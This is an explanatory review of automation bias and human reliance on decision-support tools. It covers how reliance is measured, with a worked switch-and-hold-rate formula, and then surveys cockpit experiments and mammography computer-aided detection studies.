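# Automation bias and user expertise in decision-support systems, from cockpits to everyday software

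## Decision support, automation bias and how reliance is measured

A decision-support system gives information, a warning, a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Examples include spell-checkers and programs that mark suspicious spots on breast X-rays. An autopilot is not decision support while it is flying the aircraft, because its output goes to the controls without a person deciding whether to act on it. A person using decision support can always override the tool, which means deciding something other than what it recommends.

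In 1972 Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported a trial of a program that used a patient's symptoms and the records of earlier patients to work out the most likely cause of acute abdominal pain. Among 304 patients, the program was right in 91.8% of cases, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. In the same decade, Edward Shortliffe's program MYCIN, at Stanford University, applied several hundred if-then rules to suggest antibiotics for serious infections. It did well in comparisons with specialists but never entered routine hospital use.

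US regulators required airlines to fit ground-proximity alarms to large aircraft in the mid-1970s. Collision-avoidance systems, which also instruct the pilot to climb or descend, followed in the early 1990s. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial program for marking mammograms. Parole boards used statistical scores before there were computers to calculate them, but commercial software for scoring defendants, such as COMPAS in the United States, dates from the late 1990s.

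All these tools were used by professionals, but office software brought automated suggestions to other people too. Microsoft Word began to underline misspellings as people typed in 1995, Gmail began to suggest endings for half-written sentences in 2018, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that will advise anyone on nearly anything. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, although in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI at all. Much of this use does not feel like taking advice. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter reading a shortlist and a procurement director reading a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves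 the final choice, but software has already ranked the options and left some out.

### Automation bias and the terms around it

Automation bias means relying on an automated tool's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the usual formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which people "use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

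The shortcut can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell checker did not underline it. A commission error is following wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it, as when the writer accepts a correction that turns a client's surname into a common noun, although the client's letter, open on the desk, shows the correct spelling.

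Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. If one in fifty of the invoices that accounting software clears is wrong, a bookkeeper who stops checking them is complacent, even in a month when they all happen to be correct. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a driver ignores a navigation system's warning of a closed road and has to turn back.

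The literature often conflates automation bias with overreliance. Automation bias describes how a person reached a decision, while overreliance describes how the decision turned out. A user can weigh all the evidence carefully and still side with the tool when it is wrong, or defer blindly to a tool that happens to be right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article in the philosophy of technology, also distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the user does not look at contrary evidence that is easily available, whereas in the strong form the user is aware of the evidence and follows the tool anyway. The article treats the weak form as something close to negligence and the strong form as a surrender of judgment. The distinction also matters for remedies, because showing people the contrary evidence can help only those who had not seen it.

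In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused mainly on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. Most of the research found that decision support improved performance overall, but the reviewers worried about the new errors it introduced. Wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so people who err in 20 out of 100 cases unaided would err in about 25 when given wrong advice.

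Measuring automation bias requires a control group that works without the tool, because some people who make mistakes after bad advice would have made them anyway. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found that few studies reported a statistical test against a control condition, and that studies differed widely in how they reported the bias. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* did include a control condition. Medical students prescribed drugs for invented patients on a simulated system, sometimes with correct alerts, sometimes with incorrect ones and sometimes with none. Compared with no support, incorrect decision support raised omission errors by between 24.5% and 33.3%, depending on the scenario, and between 51.7% and 65.8% of participants acted on a false alert. Correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing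 errors. Whether a hospital would see mostly benefit or mostly harm therefore depends on how often the alerts are right.

### Why people defer

Psychologists have proposed three causes of automation bias. The first is that checking takes time and thought, and a ready answer lets people skip it. The second is that users believe the computer has better data or analyzes it better than they can, so they give its output too much weight. The third is shared responsibility. People tend to work less hard in groups than alone, and a user may treat the tool as a colleague who has already done part of the checking.

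These causes lead to different predictions, so they can be tested separately. If people defer to save effort, they should defer less when a right answer matters more to them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports research that points this way, finding that people are less prone to overreliance when the task is to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss than when it is to judge the mood of a tweet. If belief in the machine matters, showing how confident the system is in each piece of advice should reduce automation bias. If shared responsibility matters, making users answerable for the result should also reduce it. Goddard and colleagues list both measures among those that do. This evidence doesn't single out one cause, and there is no strong reason to expect only one.

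In a 2010 review in *Human Factors*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. A person doing several jobs at once shifts attention away from whichever job the machine seems to be handling. When nothing bad happens for a long time, the choice seems justified and attention drifts further. The result is complacency on a monitoring task and automation bias on a decision task. This account also helps explain why people in some experiments called up data that contradicted the machine's advice but followed the advice anyway, as though they had looked at the data without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experienced users as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

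Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks, which competition between tasks doesn't explain. These were typically diagnostic tasks in which checking the tool's answer was complicated. They suggest that the common factor is cognitive load, the amount a person has to hold and process in mind at once, whether it comes from several tasks or from one hard one. If so, most of the attention account still holds. But the prescribing experiment varied load with harder scenarios and with interruptions, and neither affected the errors. Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the influences on the bias, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, an article from September 2026, cites similar findings for ambiguous or rare cases and for interfaces that encourage users to accept by default. Load probably matters, but how much, and for which tasks,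 is less settled than the reviews might suggest.

Chatbots may also contribute to automation bias because their fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this worry plausible and notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### Three kinds of experience, and what is at stake

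In this literature, "expert" can refer to someone with domain expertise, which is skill at the decision itself; experience with the tool, which is familiarity with one system and where it tends to fail; or knowledge of AI, which is a general understanding of how such systems work. A person can have one kind of expertise without another. A radiologist with thirty years' experience may be new to the hospital's software. A benefits clerk with no training in social work may know from long use that the scoring program makes mistakes about people who have recently moved house. A programmer may understand how a language model produces text but be unable to tell a good contract from a bad one.

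Domain expertise, experience with the tool and knowledge of AI could each help in a different way. Domain expertise lets a person reach the right answer without the tool and recognise a bad answer from it. Experience with the tool helps only where its mistakes have a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by separating systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random ones, which they cannot. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow the tool every time if it performs better than the user on average, and never if it performs worse. Knowledge of AI may make a person warier or more trusting in general, which is of limited use if they are not wary in the right cases.

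The experiments mostly leave such questions open because of who takes part. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that used objective data to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

The stakes of a decision are the consequences of getting it wrong. They include how bad the harm is, who suffers it, whether anyone can undo it, and whether any of it falls on the person deciding. These factors can vary independently. A wrong risk score may keep a defendant in jail for months without affecting the judge. In laboratory studies, the stakes are usually small and fall only on the person deciding. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each correct answer. People may behave differently when a patient could be harmed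 than when they could lose 12 cents.

### From agreement to appropriate reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the tool's. It is a poor measure because, as Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues point out in *Under what influence* (2026), a user may have held the same view before seeing the advice, in which case the tool changed nothing. They applied finer measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement reached 81%, but the tools' effect on decision quality varied widely between settings.

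Final accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show how people reached their decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a tool that is right two times in three and users who follow it two times in three. Users who override it only when it is wrong score 100%, while those who override it only when it is right score 33.3%, even though both groups rely on it equally often.

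Measuring how advice affects a decision requires knowing what the person thought beforehand. Participants therefore usually answer alone, then see the tool's answer and may revise their own. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this method. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the tool's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the tool was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start, because these don't show whether the person relied on the tool. A perfect user would score 1 on both.

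Their own experiment shows how the measures work. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was normally right 86% of the time. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that the program was right on exactly half. Without explanations, the switch rate was about 30% and the hold rate about 72%, so users resisted most of the advice, both good and bad. When the program also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the switch rate rose to about 39%, while the hold rate fell only slightly, to 69%.

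Reporting both numbers matters because a design change can raise one and lower the other, which an average would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar examples raised the switch rate compared with explanations that listed the important features, but lowered the hold rate compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) describes an experiment with a milder version of this problem. Written explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

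### A worked example

The two rates can be combined with accuracy in one formula. Suppose a decision has two options, one of them right. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone, *a* the tool's accuracy, *s* the switch rate and *r* the hold rate, and suppose that the person's errors and the tool's errors are independent, so that a case which defeats one is no more likely than any other to defeat the other. Then

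accuracy with the tool = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*a*·*s* + *h*(1 − *a*)·*r*

The term *ha* is the share of cases where the person and the tool are both right, and in the formula the person then always keeps their answer. In a share (1 − *h*)*a* of cases, the person is wrong and the tool is right, so the person benefits from switching. In a share *h*(1 − *a*), the person is right and the tool is wrong, so the person has to keep their original answer to be right. When both are wrong, they have chosen the same wrong option, so nothing prompts the person to change it and the final answer is wrong.

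Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time. A novice is right 60% of the time alone, usually switches to the tool's answer when she should (*s* = 0.9) and seldom keeps her own when she should (*r* = 0.3). An expert is right 90% of the time alone, switches less often (*s* = 0.5) and keeps her own answer more often (*r* = 0.8).

| Before the advice | Novice: share of cases | Novice: right in the end | Expert: share of cases | Expert: right in the end |
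|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Person wrong, tool right | 0.340 | 0.306 | 0.085 | 0.0425 |
| Person right, tool wrong | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.135 | 0.108 |
| Both wrong | 0.060 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.843 | 1 | 0.916 |

With the tool, the novice's score rises from 0.6 to 0.843. The expert's rises less, from 0.9 to 0.916, but she and the tool together do better than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is the usual argument for keeping a person in the process.

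Suppose next that both do whatever the tool recommends. Full deference means *s* = 1 and *r* = 0, which reduces the formula to *a*, so both score 0.85. The novice improves slightly, from 0.843, while the expert loses more than six points and does worse than she would have without the tool. A rule telling all users to trust the system would help the novice and harm the expert, and a rule telling them all to be sceptical of it would do the reverse.

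The novice's small gain also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that a new feature may raise accuracy solely by making people follow more of the advice. Once the novice stops overriding, he gains the 3.4 points he used to lose by rejecting right advice and loses the 2.7 points he used to gain by rejecting wrong advice. His accuracy rises slightly even though he judges the advice no better than before, so someone who saw only the accuracy figure might wrongly think his judgment had improved.

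The tool helps the expert only slightly. Her accuracy rises by 0.0425 when it corrects her mistakes and falls by 0.027 when she abandons right answers because of it. If her hold rate dropped from 0.8 to below about 0.69, the loss would exceed the gain and she would do better without the tool. Unlike a novice, she has few mistakes for the tool to correct and many right answers to lose, so whether it helps her depends almost entirely on her hold rate.

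Part of the expert's 0.916 comes from telling good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. Her level is about 0.32. A person of the same ability who followed the tool in a random 32% of disagreements would reach only 0.884, so her discernment adds about three points.

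The hotel-review experiment provides a test of the formula. Participants who got no explanations were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and the tool was right on half the reviews. Using the measured switch and hold rates, the formula predicts that these participants would score 54.3% with the tool, and they scored 53.9%. For the group that got explanations, it predicts 54.6%, and the actual score was 56.3%. The predictions are close enough to be useful, but the errors show that people do things the formula doesn't account for.

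### Passing on unfairness

The same arithmetic applies to disparity, a difference between groups of people in error rates or in how often they receive a given decision. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time for one group and 75% for another. Anyone who always defers to it passes on the full 15-point gap. If the expert in the example is equally accurate for both groups when she works alone, she scores 0.927 for the first group and 0.893 for the second, which cuts the gap to about 3.5 points.

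Collecting the terms that contain *a* shows that each point of difference in the tool's accuracy becomes *h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)*s* points of difference in the accuracy of the final decisions. This factor is 0.23 for the expert and 0.78 for the novice, so the expert passes on about 3.5 of the 15 points and the novice nearly 12. A skilled person who keeps their right answers therefore protects the people for whom the tool works badly from most of the difference.

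But the protection depends on her treating both groups even-handedly. If she were right only 80% of the time for the second group, the gap would be about 9 points. If she were equally skilled with both groups but her hold rate for the second fell to 0.5, because the tool's wrong advice about its members sounded believable to her, the gap would be about 10 points. The second case is a form of selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. Researchers have looked for selective adherence among officials who use risk scores.

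### What the independence assumption hides

Assuming that the expert and the tool err independently simplifies the calculation, but the assumption often fails in practice. A blurred scan is hard for both the radiologist and the software, and a person and a tool that learned from the same records may well share blind spots. If the tool is also wrong on every case the expert gets wrong, it can never correct her but can still mislead her, and her accuracy with it is 0.89, a little worse than alone. If the two never err on the same case, her accuracy with the tool is 0.92. Her skill, the tool's accuracy and both rates are the same in the two calculations. An organisation that knows only how accurate its staff and software are separately therefore cannot tell whether combining them will help.

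The formula also uses fixed switch and hold rates for each person, although these rates vary with the complexity of the case and the quality of the tool. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, high-ability participants had higher switch and hold rates on complex cases than on simple ones. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people soon came to rely too much on highly accurate automation and too little on weaker automation. So the hotel-review rates, measured with a tool that was right half the time, may not apply when the same tool has its normal accuracy of 86%. If they did, participants would score about 65% with a tool that scores 86% by itself, and underreliance would be by far the larger problem.

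When a decision has more than two options, as many do, people can follow advice in part. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) laid out treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a grid of fluid volumes and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. When the advice was presented in one particular way, participants given a poor recommendation tended to choose a treatment one square away from it, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions. A two-option formula would misclassify such a choice because it scores every choice as either following or overriding the advice.

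The most serious limitation of two-step experiments is that in many real decisions, as Schoeffer and colleagues observe, nobody makes an independent judgment before the tool's output appears. Asking for one changes the situation, because it is a form of cognitive forcing (an interface rule that makes users think first) and because people may cling to an answer once they have committed to it. A two-step experiment therefore measures people under better review practice (the rules and habits for checking a tool's output) than many workplaces have, and its hold rates may make users look better than they would at work. The method is also badly suited to omission errors, where the tool stays silent and the user has no advice to accept or reject. To study those, researchers plant a fault that the system fails to report and count who notices, as Mosier and her colleagues did with airline pilots.

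## Airline cockpits

Few users of decision support have as much training as airline pilots. They hold licences, fly in pairs, take regular simulator tests, and may die with their passengers if they make a bad enough mistake. Their work is also heavily automated. The crew of a Boeing 727, which entered airline service in 1964, calculated almost every navigation and performance figure themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) contrasts this with the Boeing 787, whose flight management system (the computer that plans and follows the route) calculates these figures more accurately than a person can. Other systems warn of fires and faults and list the steps for handling them, and the pilots decide whether to act.

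### The wrong engine

A twin-engined aircraft can fly on one engine, so a crew can shut down a failing engine and land, provided they pick the right one. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested crews in a flight simulator where the automated system indicated that one engine was badly damaged, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. With an electronic checklist that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

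Like the electronics, working through the steps from memory discouraged crews from gathering information. Mosier and her colleagues concluded that making a procedure more automatic is risky, whether a machine carries it out or the pilot does so from habit, because the crew then looks less at the aircraft itself.

Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) describes a 1998 experiment in which pilots of highly automated aircraft received a false warning of an engine fire. Other indications showed that the engine was normal, but every pilot shut it down. Afterwards, 67% remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, and gave them as reasons for the decision. An organisation that asks people to write down why they agreed with a tool may therefore collect sincere accounts of checks that never happened.

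Mosier thinks experience can make this kind of mistake more likely. Early pilots judged height and distance by eye, and practice gave them quick and fairly reliable intuitions. Modern pilots spend much of their time checking whether the readings on their screens agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. Mosier calls this agreement coherence, and judging it takes deliberate analysis. Pilots who know what an engine fire normally looks like may mentally fill in signs that are missing.

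Cockpit displays can make it hard for a crew to see that the automation is not doing what they intended. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. Investigators believe the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they had selected, a setting of "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, which was much too steep. Nobody had given the crew bad advice, but the instrument panel looked almost the same as it would have on a normal approach.

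Time pressure makes checking harder still. In a 2007 study, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who saw conflicting information took longer to diagnose a problem and double-checked more. When they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

In the 1998 experiment, the researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That may only be because conscientious people tend both to feel accountable and to check carefully. Imposed accountability has helped students in experiments, but it may add little for pilots because they already answer to examiners and employers.

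### The same events with and without an aid

The false-fire experiment had no group flying without automated alerts, so we can't tell how many problems pilots would have missed without them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a comparison that she and her colleagues made with 80 undergraduates. The students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red.

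Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave six false instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
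| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The unaided score of about 6 in the third row follows from the other figures by subtraction.) The report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59% accuracy, the figure in later accounts.

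Even so, the aid raised the total score by five points. Students gained about 11 points on the events it handled correctly and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. Each fault cancelled the benefit of about four correct instructions, so if students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once more than about one event in five involved a fault. This calculation counts every event equally, but in an aircraft, wrongly shutting down one engine could outweigh the benefit of many prompt button presses.

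On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more false instructions tended to follow fewer of them. Students who said it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students with and without the aid found the tasks equally difficult, and those with it steered no better.

Students who followed a false instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and trusted the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students made 18 choices, in which the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied and an airport was either near or far. They nearly always followed the more reliable source and showed no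 overall preference for the computer. A scenario about a car's warning system, given to 69 students, also produced no average bias.

This suggests that students in the simulator mostly failed to check, which is the weak form of automation bias. But comparing two percentages on a page is much easier than noticing a gauge while steering, and in other experiments people called up contrary data and followed the advice anyway. Failure to check probably explains many commission errors, but not all of them.

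### Two people, one word and a lesson

Airliners have two pilots, so one might be expected to catch what the other misses. Skitka's report describes a test of this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

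In the experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. The effect of training depended on what it covered. Participants who learned only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 false instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group, who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. This training had no effect on omission errors, and even this group followed over 40% of the false instructions.

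Student pairs are a poor substitute for an airline crew, whose members have practised dividing the work and challenging each other. But professional pilots flying in pairs in a parallel NASA simulation made the same kinds of error, and some again remembered signs of an engine fire that were not there. That study shows that having a trained crew doesn't eliminate automation bias, but it can't show whether having one reduces the bias, because no pilots flew alone.

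### When the machine is steady

Omission errors may resist training because nothing prompts a check. People can compare a false instruction with the gauges, but a failed alarm is silent, just as a working alarm is when nothing is wrong. They therefore have to decide for themselves how often to look, and they have little reason to look when the system has worked well for a long time.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people who were not pilots monitored automation. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automated system handled engine faults. They also had to notice when the system failed to handle one. They detected 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the system was their only task, they detected failures well in both conditions.

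A low detection rate doesn't prove complacency, since a busy person can miss a failure even while checking as often as is sensible. But the people with the changeable system had the same three jobs and caught more than twice as many failures, so the others could evidently have done better. Parasuraman and Manzey found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that experience doesn't prevent complacency, so this is also a problem in aviation, where engineers work hard to make equipment steady. Instructors can stage failures in a simulator, where pilots can get used to looking for them without anyone having to make real alarms unreliable and put people at risk.

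### Showing the situation or commanding an action

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Pilots normally respond to a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, which can make a tail stall worse. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two kinds of display in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

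Without an aid, pilots stalled in 30% of cases. Right advice cut this to 18%, but wrong advice raised it to 89%. Wrong advice therefore raised the stall rate about five times as much as right advice lowered it, so an aid would have to be right more than 83% of the time to prevent more stalls than it caused. That is close to the 80% threshold in the student experiment, although the tasks and people were very different. Both thresholds are rough, because people may check less as an aid becomes more accurate.

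Wrong advice did the most harm when it was given as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless an aid is perfectly reliable. The reasoning is that a pilot who has to turn a diagnosis into an action has one more chance to notice that something is wrong. But this extra step helps little if the pilot believes a wrong diagnosis. The evidence for status displays is also mixed, because a later icing experiment did not reproduce their advantage.

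Telling pilots how far to trust each diagnosis may help more than telling them an aid's overall reliability, which indicates how often to expect an error but not when. In 2006 John McGuirl and Sarter reported a simulator experiment with 30 instructor pilots. Half knew only the icing aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence from moment to moment. The pilots who saw its confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

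Commands are appropriate when there is no time to think or when several people must act together. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their collision-avoidance systems coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, one crew followed its system and descended. The other crew obeyed an air traffic controller and also descended, despite its system's instruction to climb. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Overriding an instruction might be good judgment if only one aircraft were involved, but it can be fatal when another crew is relying on compliance. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller says otherwise.

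### Choosing where to land

Most decisions in the air are less urgent than responding to a collision warning. If a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport, weighing weather, runways, fuel, medical care and the airline's preferences. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of a system to help with this choice on 32 professional pilots, eight per version. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours, and all but two were first officers.

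The baseline version put information about nearby airports in a table. Another version also ranked them and recommended up to three once an emergency had begun. A third version gave continuous support by marking possible problems at each airport in yellow and red, during normal flight as well as in emergencies, but made no recommendations. The last version combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

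The revealing scenario was a flight from Egypt to Hamburg, where a power cut had closed the airport. The system recommended Hanover, which was nearby and had good ground connections. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and Hanover was filling up. The system didn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

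| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase in the group given recommendations alone was statistically significant, and with eight pilots per group even that estimate is very imprecise. The pilots' spoken reasoning supports that finding, though. In that group, the two pilots who thought of the traffic were among the three who set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

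Continuous support could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a sensible choice. Pilots using the baseline version barely mentioned the wet runways. Some who saw the red marks said the runways were fine but still felt drawn towards Hanover. A display can steer people by what it highlights, even when it recommends nothing, which weakens any simple rule that showing the situation is safe and recommending an action is risky.

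Recommendations alone didn't save time compared with continuous support. In a scenario with an engine failure, all three forms of AI support led to faster decisions than the baseline. In another, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea, and pilots with both kinds of support decided an average of 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference was weak. Many of the pilots with both kinds had already chosen Casablanca as their emergency destination, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without having planned ahead had to check it first.

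Thirty of the 32 pilots said they valued the quick overview of information that they would otherwise have had to collect from several places. Seventeen pilots were in favour of recommendations and 11 were against. One captain compared the problem to working with a first officer. He said that if he names his preferred airport first, the first officer will simply agree, so he keeps his opinion to himself until the first officer has spoken. Several pilots wanted the software to show its recommendation only after they had made up their own minds.

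### Training, manual flying and crew checks

The captain's habit comes from crew resource management, training that teaches crews to use everyone's knowledge and to speak up. Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace the training to a series of airline accidents about forty years earlier in which investigators found the crews at fault. It first covered teamwork in the cockpit, then expanded to include cabin crew and ground staff, and later spread to other industries, most notably medicine.

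Many pilots add their own methods of checking the automation. Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, all with experience of highly automated aircraft. Some called out each change of automation mode, or pointed at the display as they read it. Others asked the other pilot to confirm every change to the flight computer, compared fuel use and arrival times with their own figures, or treated the automation "like a bad copilot". Many had developed these methods over years of flying. But one pilot who examines other pilots said that most of those he flew with did not check the automation against basic instrument readings.

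Flying by hand also preserves the skill that a pilot needs when the automation fails and keeps attention on the aircraft. About 85% of the surveyed pilots said they hand-flew as much as weather and fatigue allowed, and only 6% said they switched the automation on as soon as possible after take-off. However, people may overstate good habits in a survey, and a third of the 105 who commented on automation in general named the loss of traditional flying skills as a significant problem.

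In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path treats manual flying and monitoring as skills to train alongside the use of automation. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA warns against describing AI systems as though they were people, partly because responsibility has to stay with humans. The European Union's aviation safety agency, in guidance from the same year, separates AI that assists a person's decision from AI that shares the work or acts under supervision. It also expects developers to give users explanations they can act on.

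Other fields lack much of the checking and feedback available to pilots. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can look at separate engine instruments, but a recruiter who doubts a shortlist has no independent measure of who should have been on it. Pilots practise handling rare failures in a simulator and find out within minutes whether they responded well, whereas judges may wait years to learn how a decision turned out and may never learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. Public investigations of serious aviation accidents also lead to changes in equipment, training and rules, while a wrongly rejected job application usually prompts no inquiry.

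Adding a second person is the easiest cockpit safeguard to copy, but it did not help in the student experiment. Two people looking at the same screen can make the same mistake, particularly if each assumes that the other is checking. A second reviewer is more likely to catch an error if they consult a different source or form their own view before hearing anyone else's.

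## Breast screening and other medical images

Breast screening relied on independent second opinions long before it used AI. In most European countries two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because two readers find more cancers than one, as *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* explains. In Germany the two readers work separately, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist before anyone recalls the woman for further tests.

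*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) describes 22 specialist British readers, most of them radiologists, with an average of 13.5 years' experience and about 6,000 examinations a year each. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women they screen has cancer, so each reader sees only about 50 cancers a year. Missing a cancer may delay treatment, and a false alarm puts a healthy woman through worry and more tests.

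### Early computer marks

The first commercial programs marked suspicious areas on the mammogram so that readers wouldn't overlook them, and left readers to decide what each area was. One of them, ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers but also put an average of two marks on each case. In a British trial with 50 readers, it made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

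That trial contained few cancers that the program had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the program's marks and did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without marks.

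| Cancers in the set | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 left unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers without marks also did nine points better on the correctly marked cancers. That difference was not significant, but it may mean that they were a stronger group. If they were also nine points stronger on the unmarked cancers, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points between the groups there. Some of the unmarked cancers may also have been impossible to see. When the researchers left out six that experienced readers judged probably invisible, the figures for unmarked cancers became 33% for readers with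 marks and 54% for readers without.

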